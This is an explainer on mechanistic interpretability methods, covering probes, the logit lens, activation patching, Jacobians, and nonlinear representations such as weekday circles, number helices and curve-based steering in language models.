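# Nonlinear and per-example methods for inspecting how a language model produces a response

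## How a language model computes an answer, and what it means to inspect that

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or piece of a word that might come next. Its developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but the model learns how to turn a question into an answer during training, so nobody has written down that computation. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it from the model's internal numbers. The field's most common tools assume that each concept corresponds to one fixed direction among those numbers, and many of them describe what a model does on average over a dataset. Nonlinear methods don't make the assumption about directions, and per-example methods describe the computation behind one response to one prompt instead of an average.

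The running example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave it to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Claude answers "8".

### From prompt to answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

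$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector $h_\ell$ at one token position is an activation. Each layer only adds to this vector, so the last activation is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. It therefore makes sense to ask how much any one part contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. At the final word "is", an attention head computes a weight for each position up to and including that one, then adds a weighted mix of vectors derived from them. Without this step, no information about "spins webs" could reach the final position, where the answer has to appear. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. MLPs often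 retrieve facts, according to Barez and colleagues.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at "is" into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If "8" had a logit of 12 and "6" a logit of 9, "8" would be $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "6".

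The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model could still use it as an intermediate concept, by identifying the animal from the description and then recalling how many legs it has, all within one pass through the layers. In principle, it could instead have memorised that "webs" and "legs" together go with "8", and the output alone cannot distinguish the two routes. There is some evidence that the model did use the concept of a spider. Gurnee and colleagues could read the word from the middle layers, and the answer changed to "6" when they swapped it for "ant".

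### Directions, probes and features

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers. A concept such as "spider" is hard to identify in it from single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed vectors that each represent a concept. They measure how strongly a concept is present by projecting the activation onto its direction.

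An explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a model that has three neurons. Averaging the activations over many contexts about cats gives a candidate cat direction, say [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The activation [1.6, 0.3, 0.7] has a dot product of 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.35 ≈ 1.53 with this direction, while [0, 0.9, 0.1] has a dot product of about 0.04. The larger dot product suggests that the first activation is the one related to cats.

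A linear probe is the trained version of this. Researchers collect activations with known labels and fit a weighted sum of the entries that predicts the label. How well it works depends heavily on how they define the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish white stones from black ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "my stone" and "your stone" instead, probes on the fourth of seven layers reached 99%. The activations encoded the board in terms of whose stones were whose, which the black and white labels did not match.

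Steering changes an activation, whereas a probe only reads it. During the forward pass, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, and observes the output. The direction is often the mean activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the mean on prompts that don't. If outputs shift as expected, the direction has causal influence. This falls well short of an explanation, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use for that behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn.

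Probes and mean differences need someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network with an encoder that turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, mostly zeros, and a decoder that rebuilds $h$ as a sum of learned directions weighted by $z$. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a label. The best-known result is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet: turning it up made the model's text drift towards the bridge.

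All of these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that some concepts are directions in activation space, and in its strong form, that all of them are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a looser version of the strong form, "all or the vast majority". One good counterexample refutes the strict version, and Lee and colleagues list several, such as days of the week lying on a circle. Hardly anything could refute the weak form, and it also gives little guidance, since finding a direction for gender in one model does not establish a direction for any other concept, or for gender in another model.

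The word "linear" is also ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model stores features as directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. It shows mathematically that there is a gap between linear and nonlinear decoding even when storage is linear, so a linear probe's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't store it.

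### The logit lens

The simplest way to read a middle layer needs no training at all. The logit lens takes an activation from layer $\ell$ and applies the unembedding matrix to it directly, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Researchers usually apply the model's final normalisation first. The output is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. For the spider prompt, a researcher would take the activation at "webs" or "is" halfway through the model and check whether "spider" ranks near the top. Repeating this at every layer shows how the token's rank changes through the model. Barez and colleagues describe a pattern one might see in a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the correct continuation, C, enters the top 20 at layer 6 and ranks first by the last layer.

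This works because layers add to a shared vector, so a late activation already resembles the final one. The resemblance breaks down in earlier layers, where the model may represent "spider" in a form that $W_U$ does not map to the right token. Unrelated tokens at layer 5 are therefore little evidence about whether the concept is present. If the lens does return a clear "spider", the token is recoverable from the activation, but this doesn't show that later layers rely on it, because the lens changes nothing in the computation.

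### Activation patching

The standard test of reliance is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures the change in output. It takes two prompts and three forward passes, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains for beginners. A suitable second prompt for the running example is "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is", which differs only in the clue and has the answer "6".

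1. Run the honey prompt (the source) and save its activations.
2. Run the webs prompt (the destination) and record the logits for "8" and "6".
3. Run the webs prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the gap between the two logits with the gap from step 2.
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

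Suppose "8" leads "6" by 4 in the ordinary webs run and trails it by 1 after the patch. The effect of that activation is 4 − (−1) = 5. If "8" trails by 4 in the honey run, this single patch has moved the gap five eighths of the way from its value in the webs run to its value in the honey run.

The experiment traces only the difference between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about counting legs, so a component that handles English or leg-counting will show no effect, however important it is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation locates those that handle the language.

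The direction of copying also matters. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the originals were *necessary*. The two tests can disagree. If the answer needs both components A and B, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one ruins it. If either one is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one does no damage. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that when one attention head is removed, others can make up about 0.7 of its lost effect, so taking the measured drop at face value would underrate the head. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda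 (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corrupted prompt can also change the conclusion, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Every patch costs another forward pass, and a large model has a great many places to patch. Derivatives offer a cheaper estimate.

### Derivatives and the Jacobian

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one input changes slightly. With several inputs and outputs, the derivatives form a table called the Jacobian matrix, which has one row per output and one column per input.

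Take a toy model whose activation is two numbers, $(a, b)$, and whose later layers turn them into two logits, $ab$ and $a + b^2$. At $(2, 3)$ the logits are 6 and 11. The Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} b & a \\ 1 & 2b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The right-hand column predicts that raising $b$ by 0.1 will raise the logits by 0.2 and 0.6, which is very close to the true changes of 0.2 and 0.61. If we instead remove $b$ by setting it to 0, the Jacobian predicts drops of 6 and 18, but the true drops are 6 and 9. The estimate for the second logit is off by a factor of two because the function curves and the Jacobian gives only the slope at the starting point. Patching and ablation make large changes like this one, and a real model curves much more than $b^2$.

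In a transformer, the input is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final-layer residual stream at the same or a later position, $t'$. The Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ is a square matrix with thousands of rows. Multiplying it by $W_U$ gives the approximate effect of a small change in the input on every logit (again ignoring the final normalisation). The row of this product for "8" is the gradient of that logit. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix, as if the later layers changed nothing, gives the logit lens.

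### Present, used, or influential in general

People who say they have "found" a concept in a model can be making quite different claims, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

| Question | Methods that bear on it | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present in this activation? | Linear probe, logit lens, sparse autoencoder | An observer can decode the concept |
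| Did the model use it on this prompt? | Patching or removing it on this prompt; gradients as an estimate | Changing it changes this answer |
| Would it affect outputs across prompts in general? | Steering or patching over many prompts; an averaged Jacobian | The model has a tendency that may or may not matter here |

Gurnee and colleagues showed that information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it for the task at hand. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and read its activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. "Spanish" appeared at similar rates across tasks. Replacing it with "French" inside the model changed the answer when Claude was asked to identify the passage's language or name a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When the task was to continue the passage,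 Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement. A probe for "Spanish" would have succeeded on both kinds of task.

The toy model shows how a direction's use on one prompt can differ from its influence in general. At $(2, 3)$, increasing $b$ raises the first logit at a rate of 2. If another prompt produces the activation $(-2, 3)$, increasing $b$ lowers that logit at the same rate. The corresponding entry in the average of the two Jacobians is zero, even though $b$ mattered on both prompts. An average can also indicate that a direction has influence when it has none on the prompt being inspected.

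Averaging is still useful because it removes noise peculiar to single examples. Barez and colleagues define a component's effect on a behaviour as the mean of its effects on individual prompts. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the concept's specific role in that context, and they average over a thousand prompts to isolate the disposition. But this averaging removes the context-specific part, which is needed to explain why the model answered "8" to a particular prompt.

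## What single directions miss

Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, which is enough for a concept that is either present or absent, or that runs from weak to strong. It loses information when a concept's values relate to each other in a more complicated way. The standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the activations for the seven days form a circle, in calendar order, in the openly available language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

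### The weekday circle

Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the days are evenly spaced, 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. With Monday at angle 0, the day $n$ days after Monday has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

Projecting the days onto the axis that runs from the centre through Monday puts Monday at 1, Tuesday and Sunday at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. Monday is easy to identify from this value, but the day after it can't be told apart from the day before. Tilting the axis by 10 degrees gives all seven days different values, but Thursday and Friday are then only 0.15 apart, and real activations for the same day vary by more than that from sentence to sentence.

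Averages go wrong too. The midpoint of Monday and Thursday lies at only 0.22 of the radius, in a region that represents no day, and its angle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. So does steering with a fixed vector. The vector from Monday to Tuesday, added to Thursday, gives a point at 136 degrees and 1.76 times the radius. That is between Wednesday and Thursday, so the vector that moves Monday forward moves Thursday back. Going forward one day from anywhere on the circle takes a rotation:

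$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & -0.78 \\ 0.78 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is a matrix, so one linear layer could apply it. No single added vector could.

The circle still lies in a two-dimensional subspace, and two linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine, recover the day completely. Engels and colleagues say in a footnote that by "non-linear" they mean only that the subspace has more than one dimension. Some encodings have no linear readout, which is a different problem discussed below.

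### Testing whether one direction is enough

Activations that fill a plane may represent one two-dimensional concept or two unrelated one-dimensional concepts. To tell which, Engels and colleagues check whether the cloud of points splits into simpler parts.

Latitude and longitude would split into separate features because they are roughly independent. The weekday circle doesn't split, because its two coordinates depend on each other however we rotate the axes. For example, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second has to be 0.78 or −0.78. The *separability index* measures this dependence as the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations.

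Dog breeds would split into separate axes because they exclude each other. If ten equally common breeds each have their own axis, nine tenths of the activations are zero on any given axis. On the weekday circle, by contrast, no line passes through more than two of the seven days. The *mixture index* is the largest share of activations that fits into a thin band around some line. A concept that needs two dimensions should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

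The researchers looked for candidates by grouping the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and calculating both indices on the result. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, months 28th and years of the twentieth century 15th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and they don't know whether the other high-scoring groups mean anything. The indices are therefore useful mainly for making a shortlist.

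They also don't show that the model uses the circle. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday prompts right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got 8, even though it has the circle, so having the representation doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

For the two models that could do the task, the researchers trained a probe that maps an activation to a point on the circle. They then changed the activation at the day's token so that the probe would map it to a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved the point around the plane, including off the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle.

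This is good evidence that the circle carries the starting day, but it doesn't show how the model counts forward from there. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and others, which found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts and that a model can have a circle without using it to compute.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

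In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues found that the circle of days is closer to seven separate states than to a continuous loop. Their tests, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, cast doubt on a 2024 suggestion by Engels and colleagues that the circle might be continuous, with times of day filling the gaps. Engels and colleagues had found that in Mistral, "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

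Researchers averaged the activations for each day of the week, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day's average and changed quickly in between. They then calculated the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 at many points in the plane and used its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to measure sensitivity. The norm had seven minima, one at each day's average. These low-sensitivity regions stretched inwards and outwards like spokes.

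The time-of-day effect was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases like "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours. So Llama represents the time of day along a separate, fairly ordinary direction.

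Activations don't fall in the gaps when the model is unsure between two days either. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards as the odds evened out, but it stayed on one day's spoke. For days two apart, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. If a model is unsure between Monday and Thursday, its activation is therefore unlikely to be at the midpoint between them.

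In excerpts from web text, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. Without this correction, someone inspecting a single prompt could mistake a Monday in an unusual sentence for a Tuesday.

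The sensitivity evidence has some weaknesses. Part of the sevenfold pattern comes from the logits of the weekday names themselves, and researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations that a model normally produces. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues did not test a continuous one, such as colour.

### Curves that hold numbers

Numbers have an order, which suits a straight line, and they also have repeating properties such as the last digit, which suit a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They model the activation for a number $a$ as a generalised helix, a line combined with circles of period $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100:

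$$h_a = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

Linear regression gives the matrix $C$, which places these nine values in the residual stream.

On this account, the models add by rotating a number's position on each circle, like a clock hand. For 37 + 25, each unit on the circle of period 10 is 36 degrees, so 37 sits at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees. Adding 25 rotates it by 5 × 36 = 180 degrees to 432, which is equivalent to 72 degrees, or a last digit of 2. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 37 sits at 133.2 degrees and adding 25 brings it to 223.2, the position of 62. Neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart on this circle, so the circle of period 10 is useful for determining the last digit.

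Rotating by a variable angle requires multiplication, because $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, and no fixed matrix can multiply two parts of an activation. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the final token, MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with activation patching, inserting the fitted helix in place of the real activation. For GPT-J on addition, patching in the real activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, the first nine principal components (the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most) by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough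 to fit anything.

The helix does less well outside addition and subtraction. The principal components did better when the task was to multiply by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16 for the helix), to divide by 5 and drop the remainder (5.24 against 4.55), or to solve $x - a = 0$ (4.77 against 4.56). The models probably represent numbers with some further structure that the helix leaves out.

The helix shows why a successful linear probe can be misleading. For numbers below 100, GPT-J's first principal component rises almost linearly with the number. A linear probe for size would work well but miss the circles, which contribute most to addition. The circles without the line still scored 6.83.

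*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) reports the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model must track how many characters are already on the current line, although its input is tokens. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Yet a linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own would suggest a single direction.

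Removing this six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place, so the curve is part of how the model decides where to break lines.

The extra dimensions help the model tell nearby values apart, because 150 evenly spaced points on a straight line would need an enormous range of activation sizes. They also help it compare the character count with the line width. An attention head compares two activations with a dot product, which would just multiply the two quantities if each had only one dimension. A 50-character line with 42 characters used would give 2,100, and so would a 70-character line with 30 used, although the first has 8 characters left and the second has 40. If the quantities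 lie on curves, a head can rotate one curve onto the other so that they match when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do this, each with a different offset.

Even here, the last step is linear. Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, that boundary had an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

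### Encodings with no linear readout

In all the cases so far, a few linear probes together recover the value. Whether that works depends on the concept as well as the activations. Suppose a town collects rubbish on Mondays and Thursdays, and we want to read "collection day" from the weekday plane. No straight line separates Monday and Thursday from the other five days, because the segment from Monday to Thursday crosses the one from Tuesday to Friday. A nonlinear probe could easily separate them, for example by checking for each of the two days and combining the results.

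A stronger case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything in a single hidden vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. The smallest networks stored each token at a different order of magnitude, in layers that the researchers compare to an onion. Decimal digits are similar, in that no single multiplier turns every three-digit number into its middle digit. To get the 5 from 352, you have to subtract the 300 first.

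They arrived at this by elimination. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. To do this, they learned a rotation of the hidden vector and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then swapped those coordinates between two runs and checked whether the network produced the sequence expected from the swap. They tried the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they tried an onion edit, which replaces token A with token B by adding the difference of two learned vectors, scaled according to position.

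| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The numbers are the share of edits that worked. At 48 and 64 units, both linear edits fail almost completely, though the networks repeat 95% and 97% of sequences correctly. At 1,024 units, the linear edit is perfect and the onion edit works 94% of the time, so the onion edit's success alone doesn't rule out a linear code.

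This result convincingly refutes the claim that every feature has its own linear subspace, but it is weak evidence about today's language models because the networks were tiny, weren't transformers, and used the onion code only when their capacity was limited. The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists no later example of the code in a transformer.

### How many features fit

The recurrent networks suggest that a shortage of dimensions pushes a model away from linear codes. Theory published in 2026 puts numbers on the shortage. It assumes that the model stores features as directions and asks how many dimensions it needs to read them back. With $m$ features in total, of which at most $k$ are active at once, the activation is a sum $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $z_j$ its strength. Reading feature $i$ with a linear probe $b_i$ gives

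$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

The last sum is interference from the other active features. Among $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the largest overlaps are around $\sqrt{\log m / d}$. In the worst case, the interference from all $k$ active features has the same sign, so each overlap must be below $\epsilon/k$ to keep the total error below $\epsilon$. That takes about $k^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$ dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that no choice of directions could do much better.

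A nonlinear decoder can avoid most of the interference by finding the feature strengths with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce $h$ exactly. This requires only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions.

However, the worst case may be too pessimistic. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers one given set of active features at a time. If the directions are random, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so the total grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. About $k \log m$ dimensions are then enough for linear decoding to work with high probability.

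| Decoder | What it must handle | Dimensions grow as | With 100 active out of 1 million, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every combination of features | $k^2 \log m$ | 138,000 |
| Linear | One given combination, with high probability | $k \log m$ | 1,400 |
| Nonlinear | Every combination of features | $k \log(m/k)$ | 920 |

The last column is useful only for comparing growth. Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions for the same case with the constants included, assuming no noise, errors below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The formula also assumes random directions, but real features are not random. "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may point in similar directions, which helps when both are present. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of where this could go wrong.

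Both papers bear on sparse autoencoders, because a standard sparse autoencoder's encoder is a linear probe with a bias and a nonlinear activation function. In the worst-case setting, these additions barely increase the number of features the probe can read. Vompa concludes that a language model could pack features more densely than sparse autoencoders can read, though neither paper shows that any model does.

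Even a perfectly linear feature may need two directions, one for writing it and one for reading it. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A probe for "cat" along (1, 0) would also pick up 0.6 times the strength of "happy". The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it is better for reading "cat", but adding it to an activation would be a poor way to write "cat". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the two directions for one feature can be almost orthogonal.

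### Which concepts, models and layers researchers have tested

The linear representation hypothesis is now a very common assumption. Lee and colleagues count 447 papers from 2025 that use the term, and find that many use the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. The evidence comes from a much smaller set of experiments, some of which are described below.

| Concept | Models | Layers | Form |
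|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B | Strongest in the middle | Direction |
| Location of places, release dates of books | Llama 2, Pythia | Levels off about halfway | Direction |
| Liberal or conservative perspective | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B | Middle | Direction |
| Refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three others | Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 13B | Strongest at layer 15 of 28 | Direction |
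| Gender, plurality, translation | Llama 2 7B | Final | Direction |
| Country and capital | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | Middle and final | Direction |
| Company and chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B | Middle and final | None found |
| Days and months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B | Middle | Circle |
| Numbers in addition | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B | Final | Helix |
| Periodic table | Llama 3 70B | Several | Spiral |

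Most of these models are small and several years old. The survey covers a few larger ones, including Claude 3 Sonnet, but no current frontier model.

Some entries in Lee and colleagues' survey also need careful reading. They list the number helix under the final layer, and partly on that basis say that nonlinear representations appear most often there. But Kantamneni and Tegmark plotted their helix at the output of GPT-J's first layer and patched it in at layers throughout the model. The pattern probably reflects how the survey sorts papers more than how models work.

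The study behind the rows on capitals and chief executives found that a linear relation tends to appear only when the two names often occur together in the training data. That would explain why one relation has a direction and a very similar one doesn't, though so far the evidence is only a correlation.

The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer, but in experiments, probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone claiming linearity should specify the model, layer, concept and dataset, and state whether they are claiming that the concept is present in the model's activations or that the model uses it.

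### What directions still do well

When a model represents a set of values along a curve, each value can still have its own linear feature. On the weekday circle, only Monday has a projection above 0.8 onto the Monday axis, and the same threshold picks out every other day on its own axis. One direction is therefore enough to detect whether the model is representing Monday.

The same holds for curves from real models. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match that distribution. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. Linear probes still identified which of nine means had been used, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing.

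Researchers can exploit this with sparse autoencoders and similar tools without knowing in advance that a curve exists. In the line-breaking study, ten features, each active over its own range of character counts, closely reconstructed the curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features are easier to find, but they split one quantity into many pieces. Engels and colleagues found their circles, the best-known example of a representation that no single direction captures, by grouping features of this kind, which are themselves directions.

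Directions also steer many behaviours, including sentiment, toxicity and political slant, and Gupta and colleagues used one direction to shift a predicted train time. But a single direction works less well across a whole range of values. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350, and found that it did worse the further along the curve they applied it. When they steered in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the model's predictions at the halfway point were centred on 500 but spread far too widely. Steering along the curve largely avoided this excess spread.

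## Reading and editing information that is not encoded linearly

When a single direction doesn't capture the information, researchers can use a more flexible tool, such as a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, or a curve instead of a straight line. But a flexible tool can compute things the model never computed, which researchers then mistakenly attribute to the model. This problem gets worse with each method below, from nonlinear probes to decoders that describe an activation in English.

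### Nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe is usually a small MLP. For a yes/no label it computes

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b) + c\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit $W$, $w$, $b$ and $c$ to labelled activations by gradient descent, and report accuracy on examples they set aside. With activations of 4,096 numbers and 256 hidden units, the probe has about a million adjustable weights. A linear probe has about 4,000.

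The extra weights in a nonlinear probe can compute a label that the model doesn't represent. For example, a town might collect rubbish on Mondays and Thursdays, and a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. In the plane of that circle, a straight line can separate two days from the other five only if the two are neighbours, which is true of 7 of the 21 possible pairs. A nonlinear probe can separate all 21. It would therefore read "collection day" accurately from a model that has no information about the town, because the probe itself converts the day into the label.

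*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites a 2023 study that found a nonlinear representation of the board in an Othello model, along with later work that disputed it. The model encodes stones as "mine" and "yours", so a nonlinear probe can compute their colour by combining ownership with whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word a random label, the same one every time the word appears, and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose an MLP probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, while a linear probe scores 92% and 65%. The MLP's selectivity is 5 points and the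 linear probe's is 27, so the linear result is much better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy.

Random labels only detect memorisation, though. The Othello probe could pass this control easily, since it applies a simple rule and doesn't have to memorise anything. A second control should use alternative labels that are just as easy to compute from the same information, such as the other pairs of days in the rubbish example. If the probe reads Tuesday and Saturday as accurately as Monday and Thursday, the result shows only that the model distinguishes the days.

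Researchers have also tried penalising complex probes, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the probing literature never settled how to weigh complexity against accuracy. They also cite evidence that activations preserve nearly all of the input text. If so, a large enough probe could recover "spins webs" from an early layer of the spider prompt and work out for itself that the animal is a spider.

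### Fitting a curve and moving along it

A researcher has to find a curve before changing a value that lies on it. The number lists that Sarfati and colleagues gave to Llama-3.2-1B are a convenient example because the model has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with the distribution the numbers were drawn from. The probabilities match that distribution after about 100 numbers.

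1. Vary one quantity and hold the others fixed. Here the mean runs from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation at 100.
2. Average the activations for each value, which gives nine points.
3. Fit a smooth curve $c(\mu)$ through them (a spline, which joins short polynomial pieces).
4. Move an activation along the curve. To go from a mean of 300 to 500, a natural edit is $\tilde h = h + c(500) - c(300)$. The straight-line version adds half of $c(700) - c(300)$ instead.
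5. Check that the output has the new value and that everything else about it stayed the same.

The last step is the one that revealed the excess spread from steering in a straight line.

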